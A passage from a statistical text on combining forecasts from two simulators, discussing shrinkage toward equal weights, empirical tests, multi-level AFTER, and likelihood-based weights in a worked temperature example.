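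The gain from shrinkage can be tiny. With 30 observations and a ranking that is certain to persist, the best $s$ lowers the mean squared error from 0.553 under equal weights to 0.551. The forecaster also has to guess $\delta$ and $p$ to choose $s$. For two similar simulators and a few dozen cases, this supports equal or very nearly equal weights. Forecasters can shrink much less if they have thousands of recent cases, as in weather forecasting, or if their simulators differ greatly for a stable reason.

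Tests on real forecasts support some shrinkage but don't identify a standard amount. For their El Niño forecasts, Zhang and colleagues used a prior that favoured even weights. Bayesian shrinkage was one of the schemes in the European survey test, and few of those schemes beat the plain average for growth or unemployment. The shared weights that slightly improved the Canadian weather forecasts are also a form of shrinkage, because they remove differences in weight within each group of variants but keep those between groups.

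Qian and colleagues propose treating the plain average as another candidate. Their method, multi-level AFTER, pools the original forecasts with combinations of them, including the plain average, and weights them all by past performance. The plain average can also be a candidate when the weights are likelihoods. In the temperature example with independent errors and 30 observations, its sum of squared errors is 16.6, compared with 30 and 36.3 for the two simulators. With equal priors and $\sigma$ of 1 degree, the average gets more than 99.8% of the weight.

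If the first simulator is right instead, the errors have a correlation of 0.91. The plain average then gets a weight of 0.30 and the first simulator gets 0.67. In this case the data can help decide between averaging and selecting, but only for the calibration period.
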